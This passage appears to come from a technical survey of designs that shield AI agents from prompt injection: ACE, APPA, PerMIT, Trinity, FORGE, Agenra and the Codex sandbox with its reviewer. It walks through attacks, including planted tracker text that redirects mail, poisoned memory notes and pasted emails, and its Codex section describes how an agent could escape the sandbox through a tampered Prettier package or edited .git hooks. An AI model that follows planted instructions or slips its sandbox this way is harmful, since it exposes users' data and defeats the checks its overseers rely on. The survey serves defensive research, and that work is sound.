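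The loss of usefulness varied with the model. On InjecAgent, ACE called the expected tool without an error in 83.6% of cases with GPT-4o in both planning roles, but in only about 60% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen 2.5 72B. Answers could not be scored on InjecAgent because its simulated tools gave no meaningful output. They were scored in a more demanding test from LangChain, a maker of agent software. With GPT-4.1, ACE got the right final result on 95% of tasks with a single tool, 80% with 26 tools, and 85.7% of questions about a small database.

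One of the database questions was whether Bob and Alice live in the same city. Before it had any of the values, ACE wrote a program to look up both people, then their locations, then the cities, and compare the results. The program could branch, for example if there was no Bob, because the model had included steps for that case.

Other requests don't allow this. Suppose the user asks the assistant to investigate the most serious issue, and whoever reported it wrote that the cause is probably in last night's server log. An ordinary agent would open the log, but ACE can do so only if its program already had a step for it, and the model wrote that program without seeing the issue. The user could read the result and make a new request, but ACE handles each request separately, and its paper leaves longer exchanges for future work. Evidence from a related design suggests that the problem is serious.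 Jiang and colleagues cite a reported utility of zero for CaMeL, which also separates control from untrusted data, on AgentDyn, a benchmark of dynamic tasks. That result applies only to the configurations of CaMeL used in AgentDyn and doesn't show how ACE would do.

A fixed plan also leaves some decisions to outsiders. If the user asks the assistant to send the summary to whoever the tracker names as project lead, the program passes that field to the mail tool. Anyone who can edit the field can choose the recipient without changing the plan. ACE's labels can stop confidential data from reaching the mail tool at all, but in the examples Li and colleagues give, the labels show how secret a value is, not who supplied it.

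### APPA: permissions that shrink as the agent reads

In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) let the agent alternate between reading and acting, so it could open the server log after reading the issue, but each thing it reads may reduce what it can do next. Like Millstone and colleagues, they assume that the planner may propose any tool call. The TCB consists of a monitor between the agent and its tools, the declared properties of each tool, and the registered components that can grant exceptions or transform data.

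The monitor keeps a label (R, t) for the agent's whole context. R is the set of people who may receive information from it, and t is a level of trust. When the agent reads something labelled (R′, t′), the monitor updates the label to

(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

This is a meet, the operation Redpanda's proxy uses to combine rules, applied to everything the agent has read so far. Suppose the mail tool accepts only recipients in R, and the tool for editing issues requires the level "trusted".

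| Event | Label of the new material | Label of the context | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | None | {Ruth, Tom, outsider}, trusted | Nothing yet |
| The agent reads the issues | {Ruth, Tom}, suspicious | {Ruth, Tom}, suspicious | Mail the outsider or edit issues |
| The agent opens Tom's personnel file | {Tom}, trusted | {Tom}, suspicious | Mail Ruth |

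The monitor does not need to detect the planted sentence to block the mail to the outsider. The last row shows that one unnecessary read can make the original task impossible, even if nobody attacks the agent and the summary contains nothing from the file. The monitor cannot determine which parts of the context influenced the summary, so it treats every sentence as possibly dependent on all of it.

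The monitor checks each call against the label that the call would produce, because checking only the label before the call would miss a tool that both reads and sends. In one test scenario, a tool fetches a confidential legal packet and emails it in a single step. Before the call, the agent has read nothing confidential, so a monitor that checked only the earlier label would allow the email. The monitor checks again when the result comes back, because the result may not match the tool's declaration. It also refuses a call that would shrink the label until the agent explicitly accepts the loss, so the agent in the table would have been warned before it opened Tom's file.

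### Who may lift a restriction in APPA

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that an agent can never clear a block on recipients or trust by reading more, because each read either lowers the label or leaves it unchanged. In systems that offer no other remedy, the agent has to abandon the task or start again. After a refusal, APPA's monitor lists the remedies that the deployment allows. All but one rely on a trusted component. The exception is to accept a smaller label, which helps only when the loss of permissions was itself the obstacle.

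An authority, which may be a set of fixed rules, a person or a second model, can approve the blocked call if a mandate written in advance allows it. The approval covers only that exact call and leaves the label unchanged, so a second email to Ruth would need a second approval. If the authority is a model, a learned check decides whether to allow the exception. The mandate could still limit the model to approving recipients inside the company, so even a badly fooled model could not approve the outsider.

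A sanitizer changes the data instead. For example, a routine that removes personal details from Tom's file could return a version that Ruth may see. APPA marks the output of an unlabelled tool as unknown. When a later call depends on that output, a registered routine has to assign it a label within a preset ceiling, and the call fails if no such routine exists. Sanitizers and labelling routines are as security-critical as the monitor, because a faulty one can release data the label was meant to protect.

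The remaining remedy is to keep the material out of the main context. The agent can start a child branch, a temporary copy of itself that inherits its label, to read it instead. Reading lowers the child's label but not the parent's. Before the child reads anything, the parent fixes the form of the answer, which may contain yes-or-no values, bounded numbers or choices from a list, but no free text. In a walkthrough by Kravchenko and colleagues, a support agent uses a child to read a public issue tracker and gets back only a ticket number, a severity and a component. The agent can still write to internal databases because no free text from the tracker has reached it.

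The summary for Ruth is free text, so this channel would not carry it. The child could report the number of open issues at each severity, but the summary would have to return with its low label or pass through a trusted sanitizer. Even a severity can be wrong, since a planted instruction may cause the child to report a critical bug as minor, and the form check confirms only that the answer is one of the permitted values. Whoever deploys the system decides whether to treat that answer as trusted, and that decision becomes part of the TCB. Discarding a child doesn't undo any call it has already made.

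### How much work APPA saved

Kravchenko and colleagues tested the design with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They used 24 tasks from AgentThreatBench, an existing suite, and 20 office scenarios of their own called Bench-Corp. In half of the runs, an added prompt encouraged the agent to take shortcuts and obey embedded instructions. They scored the runs by what happened, such as which messages were sent and which files changed, and did not use a model as a judge.

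With APPA, no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. On Bench-Corp, the agents completed 88% to 90% of the tasks, depending on the model. With permissive policies they completed 90% to 92.5%, but attacks succeeded in 30% to 39.5% of those runs. On AgentThreatBench, the agents with APPA completed 64.2% to 76.7% of the tasks.

The Luna agent completed 88% of Bench-Corp with everything enabled, 56.5% without child branches, and 35% when the monitor no longer suggested remedies. No attack succeeded in any of these versions. The drop in completion supports the claim that agents stall when labels keep tightening, and that giving them a way around a block matters as much as blocking them. The drop probably overstates the benefit for ordinary work, because Bench-Corp was built to exercise these mechanisms. The 1,320 runs also repeat only 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 different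 tasks would be.

The study compares APPA with two policies built on FIDES, an earlier system that also tracks labels. On Bench-Corp, both policies completed fewer than half of the tasks and let attacks through in 26% to 35% of runs. But they did not encode several of the rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as exact recipients and a required order of steps, so the gap is weak evidence about FIDES itself. On AgentThreatBench, one of the FIDES policies completed more tasks than APPA with DeepSeek, 72.5% against 64.2% under the ordinary prompt. It completed more because it left the path from memory to the user unchecked, and attacks used that path under the shortcut prompt.

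### PerMIT: arguments that must match exactly

An agent with persistent memory keeps notes between sessions, and a planted instruction can remain in them. Suppose the assistant saved the outsider's issue in March. In May the user asks it to send the new summary to the usual people, and the assistant uses the saved text to identify them. A defence that checks only the current session would find no untrusted tool result.

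Jiang and colleagues at Stony Brook University and AWS AI Labs designed PerMIT for this case. They assume an attacker can control web pages, tool outputs, external files and code. PerMIT trusts only what the user typed and the exact values that someone confirmed at a gate. As in the dual LLM pattern, a protected planner chooses the steps while a quarantined reader searches the untrusted notes. The planner receives handles in place of untrusted text, but once a value is confirmed, the planner can read it and change its plan.

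The guarantee for actions is that each argument of a sensitive tool is identical, byte for byte, to something the user typed or something the gate has confirmed for that tool. If the user typed Ruth's address, it goes through. The outsider's address triggers a confirmation request that shows the address, the user's original instruction and the source of the value, so the user can see that the address came from an issue in the tracker. If the mail tool counts as sensitive, the text of the summary also needs confirmation, because the user did not type it.

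A second guarantee covers the planner's reasoning. Take two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same typed input, the same starting state for the planner and the same random choices, but with different untrusted notes. Let DT be everything the gate displayed, including the decisions, and let Beh be the planner's operations, tool calls and replies. Then

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

Hidden notes can change what the planner does only if they also change something the gate displays. This is a form of noninterference with an exception for the displayed values. It depends on the software labeling sources correctly and displaying values faithfully, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone looking at the display will make the right decision.

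A confirmation in PerMIT also lasts longer than an approval in APPA, which covers only one exact call. PerMIT's confirmation applies to one value and one tool, regardless of the task, the time or the other arguments. If the user confirms a salary summary in a mail to Ruth, and later an agenda in a mail to a contractor, the agent may send the salary summary to the contractor without asking again, even though the user never saw that combination. Reusing confirmations spares people repeated requests, which they may stop reading, but Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this kind of remembered approval.

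PerMIT slows work that involves a lot of new text. An assistant answering twenty customers must write twenty new messages, and each needs confirmation if the mail tool is sensitive. Correcting one letter of a confirmed address also makes it a new value. A task's next step can depend on a note if someone first releases the relevant part of the note to the planner.

### A person, a model or other users at the gate

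A person or a model can operate PerMIT's gate. Jiang and colleagues tested several options on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a planted note stays dormant until a later session. The table gives a usefulness score out of 100 (the harmonic mean over seven abilities), then the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Configuration | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
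| Searchable memory, no defence | 82 / 0 | 67 / 10 | 54 / 80 | 99 / 20 |
| PerMIT, gate accepts everything | 96 / 0 | 91 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 86 / 0 |
| PerMIT, gate always right | 96 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 86 / 0 |
| PerMIT, planner's own model at the gate | 90 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 89 / 0 | 79 / 0 |
| PerMIT, Qwen 3.5 4B at the gate | 77 / 0 | 78 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 80 / 0 |

Attacks rarely succeeded even when the gate accepted everything, so the zeros in the last two rows are weak evidence that a model at the gate can prevent attacks. Jiang and colleagues also note that nobody has yet searched for payloads designed to fool these verifiers. The small Qwen model's wrong refusals cut Kimi's score from 90 to 50. The higher scores in the PerMIT rows may come partly from PerMIT's reader, which searches memory differently than the undefended system does.

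Other users can lift a restriction too. In the shared version of PerMIT, a note that enough people have confirmed for a tool becomes available to everyone without a further check. In a simulated community of 120 users, this reduced confirmations by an average of 2.36 per person, or 38%. Under the reviewer error rates that Jiang and colleagues assumed, a poisoned note has at most a 0.9% chance per attempt of being cleared this way, but the risk rises if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. In a live test with communities of up to 90 agents, none of 12 planted notes was cleared. However, agents from a single model family did all the reviewing in each community, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

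### When the user pastes in someone else's words

All three designs treat the user's request differently from other text, but users often paste other people's words into it. Suppose a user pastes in a customer's email and asks the assistant to summarise for Ruth the issues it mentions. Near the end, the email asks for a copy to be sent to another address.

ACE is the most exposed, because its first model treats the whole request as trusted. That model may write a program with two recipients, and the later phases will protect that program from interference by tools. The label check could still stop confidential issues from reaching the mail tool, but it can't detect that the second address came from the customer.

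APPA doesn't count raw user input as part of the TCB, so a pasted instruction can't grant an exception. However, APPA lowers the label when the agent admits data from a tool, and pasted text doesn't arrive through one. Unless the deployment gives the request a lower label at the start, the agent can follow the email with every permission of a trusted context. This matters less in the running example, because once the agent reads the issues, the outsider drops out of R and the monitor refuses the second recipient regardless of who asked for it. But before that read, the monitor would let the agent edit an issue as the email instructs.

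In PerMIT, the result depends on whether the software records pasted text as the user's typing. If it does, the customer's address exactly matches trusted input and goes to the mail tool without a confirmation. The interface also mediates input channels, so an implementation could instead mark pasted text as external and send the address to the gate. That would work only where the software can distinguish external text from the user's own, which it can't do if the user retypes the address by hand.

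Putting the email in a separate field that the planner can refer to but not read would keep a record of where it came from. ACE could then write a program that loads the email, picks out the issues and mails a summary to Ruth. This design fails when the user writes "please do what this customer asks", because the task is in the untrusted text and some model has to read it to find out what to do. The user has in effect let the customer influence the agent's actions. The remaining defense is to limit which actions any such email can cause, either with a rule or by having a person approve each action.

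The user may also be the attacker. An employee who wants to leak the issues can type the outsider's address, and PerMIT will accept it as trusted input. In ACE, the user declares how sensitive the request is. These two designs mainly protect a user from other people's text. An organisation that must also guard against its own users needs a limit those users can't set, such as the data owner's ceiling in Redpanda's proxy.

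## What is proved about monitors outside the model, and what the proofs assume

Redpanda's proxy, ACE, APPA and PerMIT all rely on ordinary software that can refuse a call regardless of what the planner proposes. Several papers from 2026 try to prove that such software works. Unlike a test, a theorem can cover every output the planner could produce, including those caused by attacks nobody thought to test. But a deployed agent gets this guarantee only if its builders meet the theorem's conditions.

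### Why training can't guarantee the separation

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that no amount of training can guarantee that a model obeys only the right text. They work at Los Alamos National Laboratory and have scientific assistants in mind, such as an agent that reads a paper containing instructions in white text on a white background. A system has command-data separation, in their definition, if a trusted part of it sorts every input into one of two classes:

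prov : inputs → {command, data}

Sorting inputs into commands and data has to depend on an authenticated channel or a fixed form of representation, never on an interpretation of the content. The system must be able to check an input's class before anything runs, and an attacker must not be able to change that class. No input classed as data may trigger an operation reserved for commands. Older systems meet these requirements. A processor looks up whether a page of memory is executable instead of inferring it from the page's bytes, and a database can receive a query separately from the values that fill it.

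A language model usually receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tracker's reply as one sequence of tokens (word fragments). The markers between them are also tokens, so an attacker can imitate them. Bhattarai and Vu claim to prove that if a system decides what counts as a command using only this content and the model's own computation, some text written by an attacker will pass for a trusted instruction with non-zero probability. The claim also covers a second model that reviews the same text.

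The proof is only a sketch. If the decision depends on content alone, identical text gets identical treatment whoever wrote it, so an attacker can copy a genuine command. The theorem's weakness is that it shows only that the attacker's chance of success is non-zero. Someone guessing a 128-bit secret key at random also has a non-zero chance, about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸, but keys are still useful because that chance has a known, tiny bound. No one has such a bound for a model, and the theorem doesn't supply a rate either, so a designer can't use it to tell whether a given model would follow one planted instruction in ten or one in a billion.

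The rate matters a great deal in practice. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. If it succeeds one time in a million, that chance is 0.005%. Bhattarai and Vu accept that training can lower the success rate and that many deployments may never suffer an attack. Their case against relying on training is strongest where a single success would leak a credential and the attacker can keep trying.

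### A gate that never runs a denied action

The Trinity Defense Architecture treats the model as untrusted. It combines a gate for actions, labels on information, and a split between the component that reads outside material and the component that acts. Unlike the planner in the dual LLM pattern, Trinity's planner reads untrusted text, so an outsider can influence what it proposes. The gate has to stop bad proposals.

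The gate accepts only actions from a finite list A, with typed parameters. A deterministic function σ takes the action, its parameters and the context, such as the user's identity and the labels on the data, and returns allow or deny. If σ allows the action, a trusted adapter turns it into a real tool call. Bhattarai and Vu's second theorem is that if σ is correct, contains no language model and mediates every action, then no sequence of model outputs can make the system run an action that is outside A or that σ denies.

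This follows almost directly from the conditions. If every action passes through σ and a denial is final, then a denied action doesn't run. The theorem is still useful because it shows that the guarantee depends on meeting the conditions, not on how the planner behaves. Builders have to establish complete mediation, for example, separately for each deployment, tool by tool. A tool that runs any command line would undermine the gate, because permitting that one action would permit countless others. Trinity therefore excludes unbounded free-form execution, which makes it a poor fit for coding agents that depend on a shell.

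The labels raise a similar difficulty. One of Trinity's sample rules forbids emailing confidential material unless someone has explicitly released that material, which stops a planted instruction to mail out a private login key. But the planner might encode the key or paraphrase a secret document, and then the text of the email would no longer show where it came from. To catch such emails, the gate would need a record of everything the planner had read, and it would then also block harmless mail, as APPA does.

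Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorisation security, which stops forbidden actions, from overall safety, which also covers harm done through permitted actions. For example, the gate can't stop planted text from making the agent leave a serious bug out of a permitted summary for Ruth.

The paper proposes criteria for testing Trinity but reports no tests. The criteria include zero executed violations on injection benchmarks, fewer than 5% of harmless actions blocked, and less than a 10% loss in task success. The theorem covers only the first criterion, which a gate that blocked every action would also meet.

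### Rules that no monitor can enforce

Even a perfect monitor cannot enforce some rules. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that watch a system's steps and stop it when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor knows what has happened so far in the current run, but not what will happen later or in other runs. The paper proves that it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing must never happen. Whether a run breaks such a rule depends on that run alone, and any violation shows up after finitely many steps and cannot be repaired by later ones.

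His example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it to the second state, where it refuses every send. The rule is easy to enforce but too crude for the assistant, which has to read the issues before writing to Ruth.

A requirement that Ruth eventually receives the summary isn't a safety property, because any unfinished run could still deliver it. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) explains why by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure by refusing the logins, but it can't enforce delivery within three time units of a request, because it can't stop time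 from passing. Similarly, a monitor can keep the assistant from mailing the outsider, but it can't make the assistant mail Ruth by five o'clock.

Monitors can't exactly enforce a ban on information flow, for a different reason. Telling whether a search count reveals a hidden address, as in the test of Redpanda's proxy, requires comparing the run with another in which the address is different, and the monitor sees only one run. Schneider notes that monitors advertised as preventing information flow actually enforce a stricter rule that is sufficient to prevent it. This explains why APPA blocks the email of a summary to Ruth after the agent opens Tom's file, even if the summary contains nothing from the file. More precise labels can reduce such refusals but can't eliminate the gap between the rule enforced and the rule people want. PerMIT's guarantee about pairs of runs is consistent with this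 limit because it comes from a proof about how the system is built, and such a proof can cover every possible run.

### FORGE: rules over a graph of events

A monitor can make much finer distinctions than Schneider's two-state example if it keeps track of how events are connected. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues built one called FORGE (*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026). It records each message, tool call and tool result, and links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it. For instance, a model's reply depends on every message in its history.

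The policy is written in Datalog, a database language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. The symbol ":-" means "if":

```
Tainted(x) :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on something tainted. Similar rules trace secrets. The last line denies an external message that depends on both tainted events and secrets, so it would block the summary to the outsider if the project contained confidential issues. FORGE evaluates the rules before each action, and a denial overrides any permission. Evaluating these rules on a finite set of facts always finishes, so the monitor always reaches a decision.

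FORGE, a system by Palumbo and colleagues, guarantees that no action denied by the policy runs, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action and gives the policy accurate facts. It doesn't intercept raw network connections that bypass the software libraries it instruments. Its graph may also be incomplete if one operation starts several tasks at once.

The researchers tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, with an agent running on GPT-4o. In all four configurations below, the agent saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results. Each figure is the mean of five sweeps, each with 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked runs.

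| Added protection | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model chooses the permitted tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with rules from FIDES | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with its own provenance rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The last two rows use the same monitor, so the large difference in completed work comes from the policy. Under the FIDES rules, the monitor refuses any consequential call once the context contains untrusted text. Under the provenance rules, it checks whether the user requested the call's effect and where each argument came from. Even so, the provenance rules reduce the harmless work completed by about 21 percentage points, far more than Bhattarai and Vu would accept. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might recover better from a refusal.

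AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even when FORGE blocked the call. Without those, the attack success rates fall to 0.3% for the FIDES rules and 0.2% for the provenance rules. The remaining successes were in the agent's final answer, which FORGE didn't mediate in this test.

With FORGE, the average task success of three newer models on a customer-service benchmark rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on shop tasks, though Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly worse on the airline tasks. Refusals came with an explanation, which often gave the agent a chance to correct itself. Some airline rules rely on facts taken from the conversation, such as the customer's stated reason for cancelling, so a customer who gives a false reason can change the result even though the rule is fixed.

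### Agenra: a monitor with a proved core

FORGE's guarantee depends on its code working as described. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) proved properties of the decision-making code itself. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that checks each step of a proof. Their main example is an agent that extracts the public fields of a private report, looks up Alice's address and sends her the result once.

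A policy for the assistant and Ruth could include these lines in Agenra's syntax:

```
resolve ruth: Lookup() -> email
flow allow outgoing { to: sink carrying: { sensitivity: == Public } }
origin mail_body { via: Send argument: body producer: PublicFields }
message.send(@ruth) { args: [recipient, body] quota: 1 }
```

The "resolve" line takes Ruth's address from one designated directory lookup. The "flow" line allows only public data to leave, and the "origin" line requires the email body to come from a routine that selects public fields. The last line permits one message to that address. Both the user's list and the application's must include this permission, much as Redpanda's owner and agent policies must both allow a call.

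The planner names a stored value instead of supplying the email's text directly, and the monitor retrieves that value with its label and history. When a call uses several values, the combined label takes the highest sensitivity among them and is trusted only if all of theirs are. If the monitor allows the call, it deducts the call from the quota before the mail tool runs. A failed attempt also uses up the permission, so the planner can't send the email twice by retrying after an unclear error.

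Shivakumar and colleagues prove that every admitted call stays within both lists and their quotas, and that each argument has the origin its rule requires. If an application requires approval for a call, each approval covers one exact call and can be used only once. They also prove that no public message can derive from a confidential source except through a trusted release step, such as the routine that selects public fields. That result assumes accurate labels and a complete record of which values each operation used.

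Other proofs concern changes to a policy. Suppose an agent may delete A once and B once, and the policy lists the permission for B first. The monitor counts each call against the first permission that fits and has quota left. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either object. Deleting A now uses up that permission, so the edited policy blocks a legitimate task, deleting A and then B, and allows a forbidden one, deleting A twice. Redpanda's meet avoids this problem because its result doesn't depend on the order of the rules, but a meet alone doesn't count earlier calls.

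Agenra can certify that a revised policy still allows every sequence of calls the old one did. In a test on 51 revisions written by the researchers, it certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that broke one. But preserving these sequences doesn't make a policy safe. For example, raising the email quota from one to two preserves every old sequence but also permits a second email.

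The proofs leave out much of the running system. Unproved Python code translates the policy, carries data to and from the Lean core, and must then call exactly the tool the core approved, with exactly the approved arguments. The builders also have to trust Lean's compiler, the labels on incoming data, the routines that remove secrets and the descriptions of what each tool does. In one test, a batch tool did more than its description declared, and the monitor allowed a deletion nobody had authorised. The proofs also assume that calls happen one at a time. A serious error is therefore most likely to be in the unproved code and descriptions around the core.

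### What seven papers put in the trusted computing base

Two more designs show how widely these lists vary. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that fits into existing agent software and checks both who authorised an action and where its data came from. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that manages agents somewhat as an operating system manages programs.

The component that checks or carries out calls is trusted in all seven papers in the table. "Assumed" means the paper states the item as a condition of its guarantee but doesn't list it among the trusted parts. A dash means the item isn't on the paper's list of trusted parts.

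| Paper | Tool adapters | Labels or provenance | Policy and its author | Approval channel | Storage | Host system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattarai and Vu (Trinity) | Yes | Yes | Assumed | – | Audit log | – |
| Shivakumar and colleagues (Agenra) | Yes | Yes | Assumed | Yes | – | Compiler and runtime |
| Palumbo and colleagues (FORGE) | Yes | Yes | Assumed | – | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues (AGATE) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Access controls |
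| Zhang (Agent libOS) | Yes | Within the runtime | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kravchenko and colleagues (APPA) | Tool descriptions | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Dehghantanha and Homayoun (survey) | Yes | – | – | – | Secrets and document indexes | Sandbox |

A system with a short list of trusted components may still have many points of failure, because the list may be incomplete. FORGE lists three, while Agent libOS lists about a dozen, including the Python interpreter, the database and any administrator who can edit it. But FORGE intercepts calls inside Python programs, so anyone who controlled the interpreter or the operating system could bypass it too. A fair comparison of the two designs requires lists that cover the same layers of the system.

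Labels appear in nearly every row, and AGATE's tests show that they can be wrong. AGATE recognises copied material partly by matching fragments of text, which is an imperfect test of origin even though the checks are deterministic. As a result, rewriting a parameter got data past the check, and legitimate reuse of text led to refusals in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios.

The survey by Dehghantanha and Homayoun is the only one of the seven to list the model's weights and system prompt, although it also calls the model an untrusted code generator. Tampering with the weights can't make a sound monitor run a forbidden call, because such a monitor blocks forbidden calls whatever the model proposes. The weights therefore belong on the list only for guarantees that depend on how the model behaves, such as that it will follow a rule found only in the system prompt. A designer who uses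 the survey's list should identify those guarantees, because no proof about the monitor covers them.

### A correct monitor with a wrong rule

None of these proofs shows that the policy expresses what its author meant. Suppose the company wants summaries of the engineering project to go only to people working on it. An administrator writes a rule that permits mail to any participant in the project:

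```
Allow(a) :- SendsMail(a, r), Participant(r).
```

The tracker counts anyone who has filed an issue as a participant. The outsider filed one, so when the planner follows the planted sentence and adds the outsider's address, the monitor permits the message. The monitor has intercepted the call, used accurate facts and applied the rule correctly. Bhattarai and Vu's theorem still holds, because σ never denied anything. Another rule against sending secrets would help only if somebody had labelled the issues as secret.

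Shivakumar and colleagues, who designed the policy language, met this problem in their own example, a policy that fits on one page and needed two corrections. The original policy let only public text go to Alice, but it didn't require the text to come from the report, so unrelated text could reach her. They added a rule that the body must come from the routine that selects public fields. An attacker's text could still pass through that routine and use up the single release meant for the report, so they added another rule about the routine's input.

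Software like Agenra can help find such errors by searching a model of the tools for sequences that do something forbidden and sequences that complete useful work. The researchers made 67 systematic changes to policies and found that 5 allowed something forbidden, 22 lost useful work and 2 did both. Another 7 were invalid, and the remaining 31 didn't change the result. However, someone has to define "forbidden" and "useful" separately from the policy. If the administrator defines a forbidden message as one sent to a non-participant, the rule that admits the outsider passes the search.

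Palumbo and colleagues also let a language model translate a written policy into Datalog, but warn that the model may drop a condition or invent a rule. They check that each requirement has a matching rule and that each rule has a source in the text. With this option, the guarantee depends partly on the model's translation being correct. The translation happens before the agent starts work, so a person has time to read the rules and correct them.

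## OpenAI's Codex: an operating-system sandbox with a second model at its edge

Bhattarai and Vu's gate excludes tools that can run any command line, but a coding agent depends on them. Such an agent compiles programs, runs tests and calls whatever utilities a project uses, and nobody could list all of these commands in advance. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, therefore runs its commands inside a sandbox and leaves most of what they do there unchecked. Until April 2026, the user decided whether to allow the agent's requests to go beyond the sandbox. Since then, a second model can decide instead.

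### What the operating system enforces

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of protection in Codex. The sandbox mode limits which files a command can change and whether it can use the network. The approval policy determines when Codex must ask before acting, for example when it needs to leave the sandbox. The settings are separate, so a user can turn off approval prompts and keep the sandbox.

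OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists three common modes. In read-only mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, the default for local work, it can also edit files in the project folder and run routine commands. Danger-full-access mode removes the file and network limits. The operating system enforces the limits, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux. The limits also apply to any program that a command starts, such as a package manager or test runner.

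Suppose a developer asks Codex to fix a bug described in an issue, and an outsider has written there that the fix requires uploading a configuration file to the outsider's server. The planner may follow the instruction and run an upload command, but under the default settings the operating system refuses the connection, regardless of what the planner has read.

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (November 2026) describes the current defaults, which let commands write to the project folder but not to its .git and .codex directories. The .codex directory holds Codex settings, and .git holds the project's history and hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. An agent that could edit these files might loosen its own limits or plant code that runs later outside the sandbox. Protecting the history also makes it easier to undo bad edits.

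Reading is much less restricted because compilers and build tools need files from outside the project. Commands can read most of what the user's account can read, which may include files containing API keys. The block on network access stops a command from sending those keys out, so their secrecy depends on the block and on whoever can approve exceptions to it.

An agent can do some harm without being granted any exception to the sandbox. In OpenAI's example, the agent puts malicious code into the project's installed copy of Prettier, a program that formats source code. Git often ignores the folder that holds such packages, so the change may not show up among the edited files. If the developer's editor runs Prettier on every save, the next save executes the malicious code outside the sandbox. The agent has permission for every write it makes, so it never has to ask for approval.

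The sandbox also covers only local commands. For tools connected through MCP, Codex relies on the approval policy, and it always requests approval before calling a tool whose description marks it as destructive. An inaccurate description might not trigger that request, so the description is part of the TCB, as in APPA.

### Who can override whom

The last word on a request depends on the sandbox mode, the approval policy and the choice of reviewer.

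| Setting | Inside the sandbox | Beyond the sandbox | Last word on a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Codex acts without asking | The user approves or refuses | The user |
| Auto-review | Codex acts without asking | A reviewer agent approves or refuses | The reviewer |
| Sandbox on, no questions | Codex acts without asking | Codex can't ask, so the block stands | The sandbox |
| Full access | There is no sandbox | Codex acts without asking | The planner |

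Under full access, neither a sandbox nor an approver can stop a command. The planner is still trained to obey OpenAI's policy, but the designs in the previous sections are meant to avoid depending on training for protection.

Prefix rules can also set exceptions in advance. Each rule allows, forbids or requires approval for commands that begin with certain words, and an allowed command runs outside the sandbox without an approval prompt. In the default mode, users can approve a type of action for the rest of the session.

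Auto-review gives the user less power over an individual action than the default mode does. After a denial, the user can enter the command /approve to authorise one retry of that exact action. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the retry still goes to the reviewer, which sees the user's approval but can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. However, users can normally remove this limit by switching modes mid-session or editing the reviewer's policy.

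An administrator can take those choices away. In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) describes settings that its staff cannot override. The settings require every session to run in read-only or workspace-write mode, which rules out full access. They also allow expected network destinations, block some, such as pastebin.com, and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Under such settings, the administrator ranks above the user, much as the data owner ranks above the agent's builder in Redpanda's proxy.

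OpenAI has since made the sandbox settings more precise. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes built-in profiles matching the three modes, and users can also define their own. *Codex Permission Profiles*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, adds that a profile can deny access to particular files, such as those ending in .env, where developers often keep passwords. With such a rule, a mistaken approval could expose fewer secrets.

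Auto-review remains optional in Codex, but other software can turn it on. Starry Hope's *How to Use OpenAI Codex on Omarchy*, a guide tested in November 2026, reports that the Omarchy operating system starts Codex with the flag "--approve-for-me". An Omarchy user may therefore have a model as the approver without having chosen one.

### How a request reaches the reviewer

The reviewer is itself a Codex agent whose only job is to decide whether a proposed action may cross the boundary. It receives the exact request and a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and results. It doesn't receive the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing information without changing anything, but rarely does.

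The reviewer's policy sorts actions by risk. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. A high-risk action also needs enough authorisation from the user and must not match a rule that denies it. The reviewer always refuses critical-risk actions. If the review crashes, times out or returns an unreadable answer, the action doesn't run. After a timeout, Codex also tells the main agent that the timeout alone is not evidence of danger.

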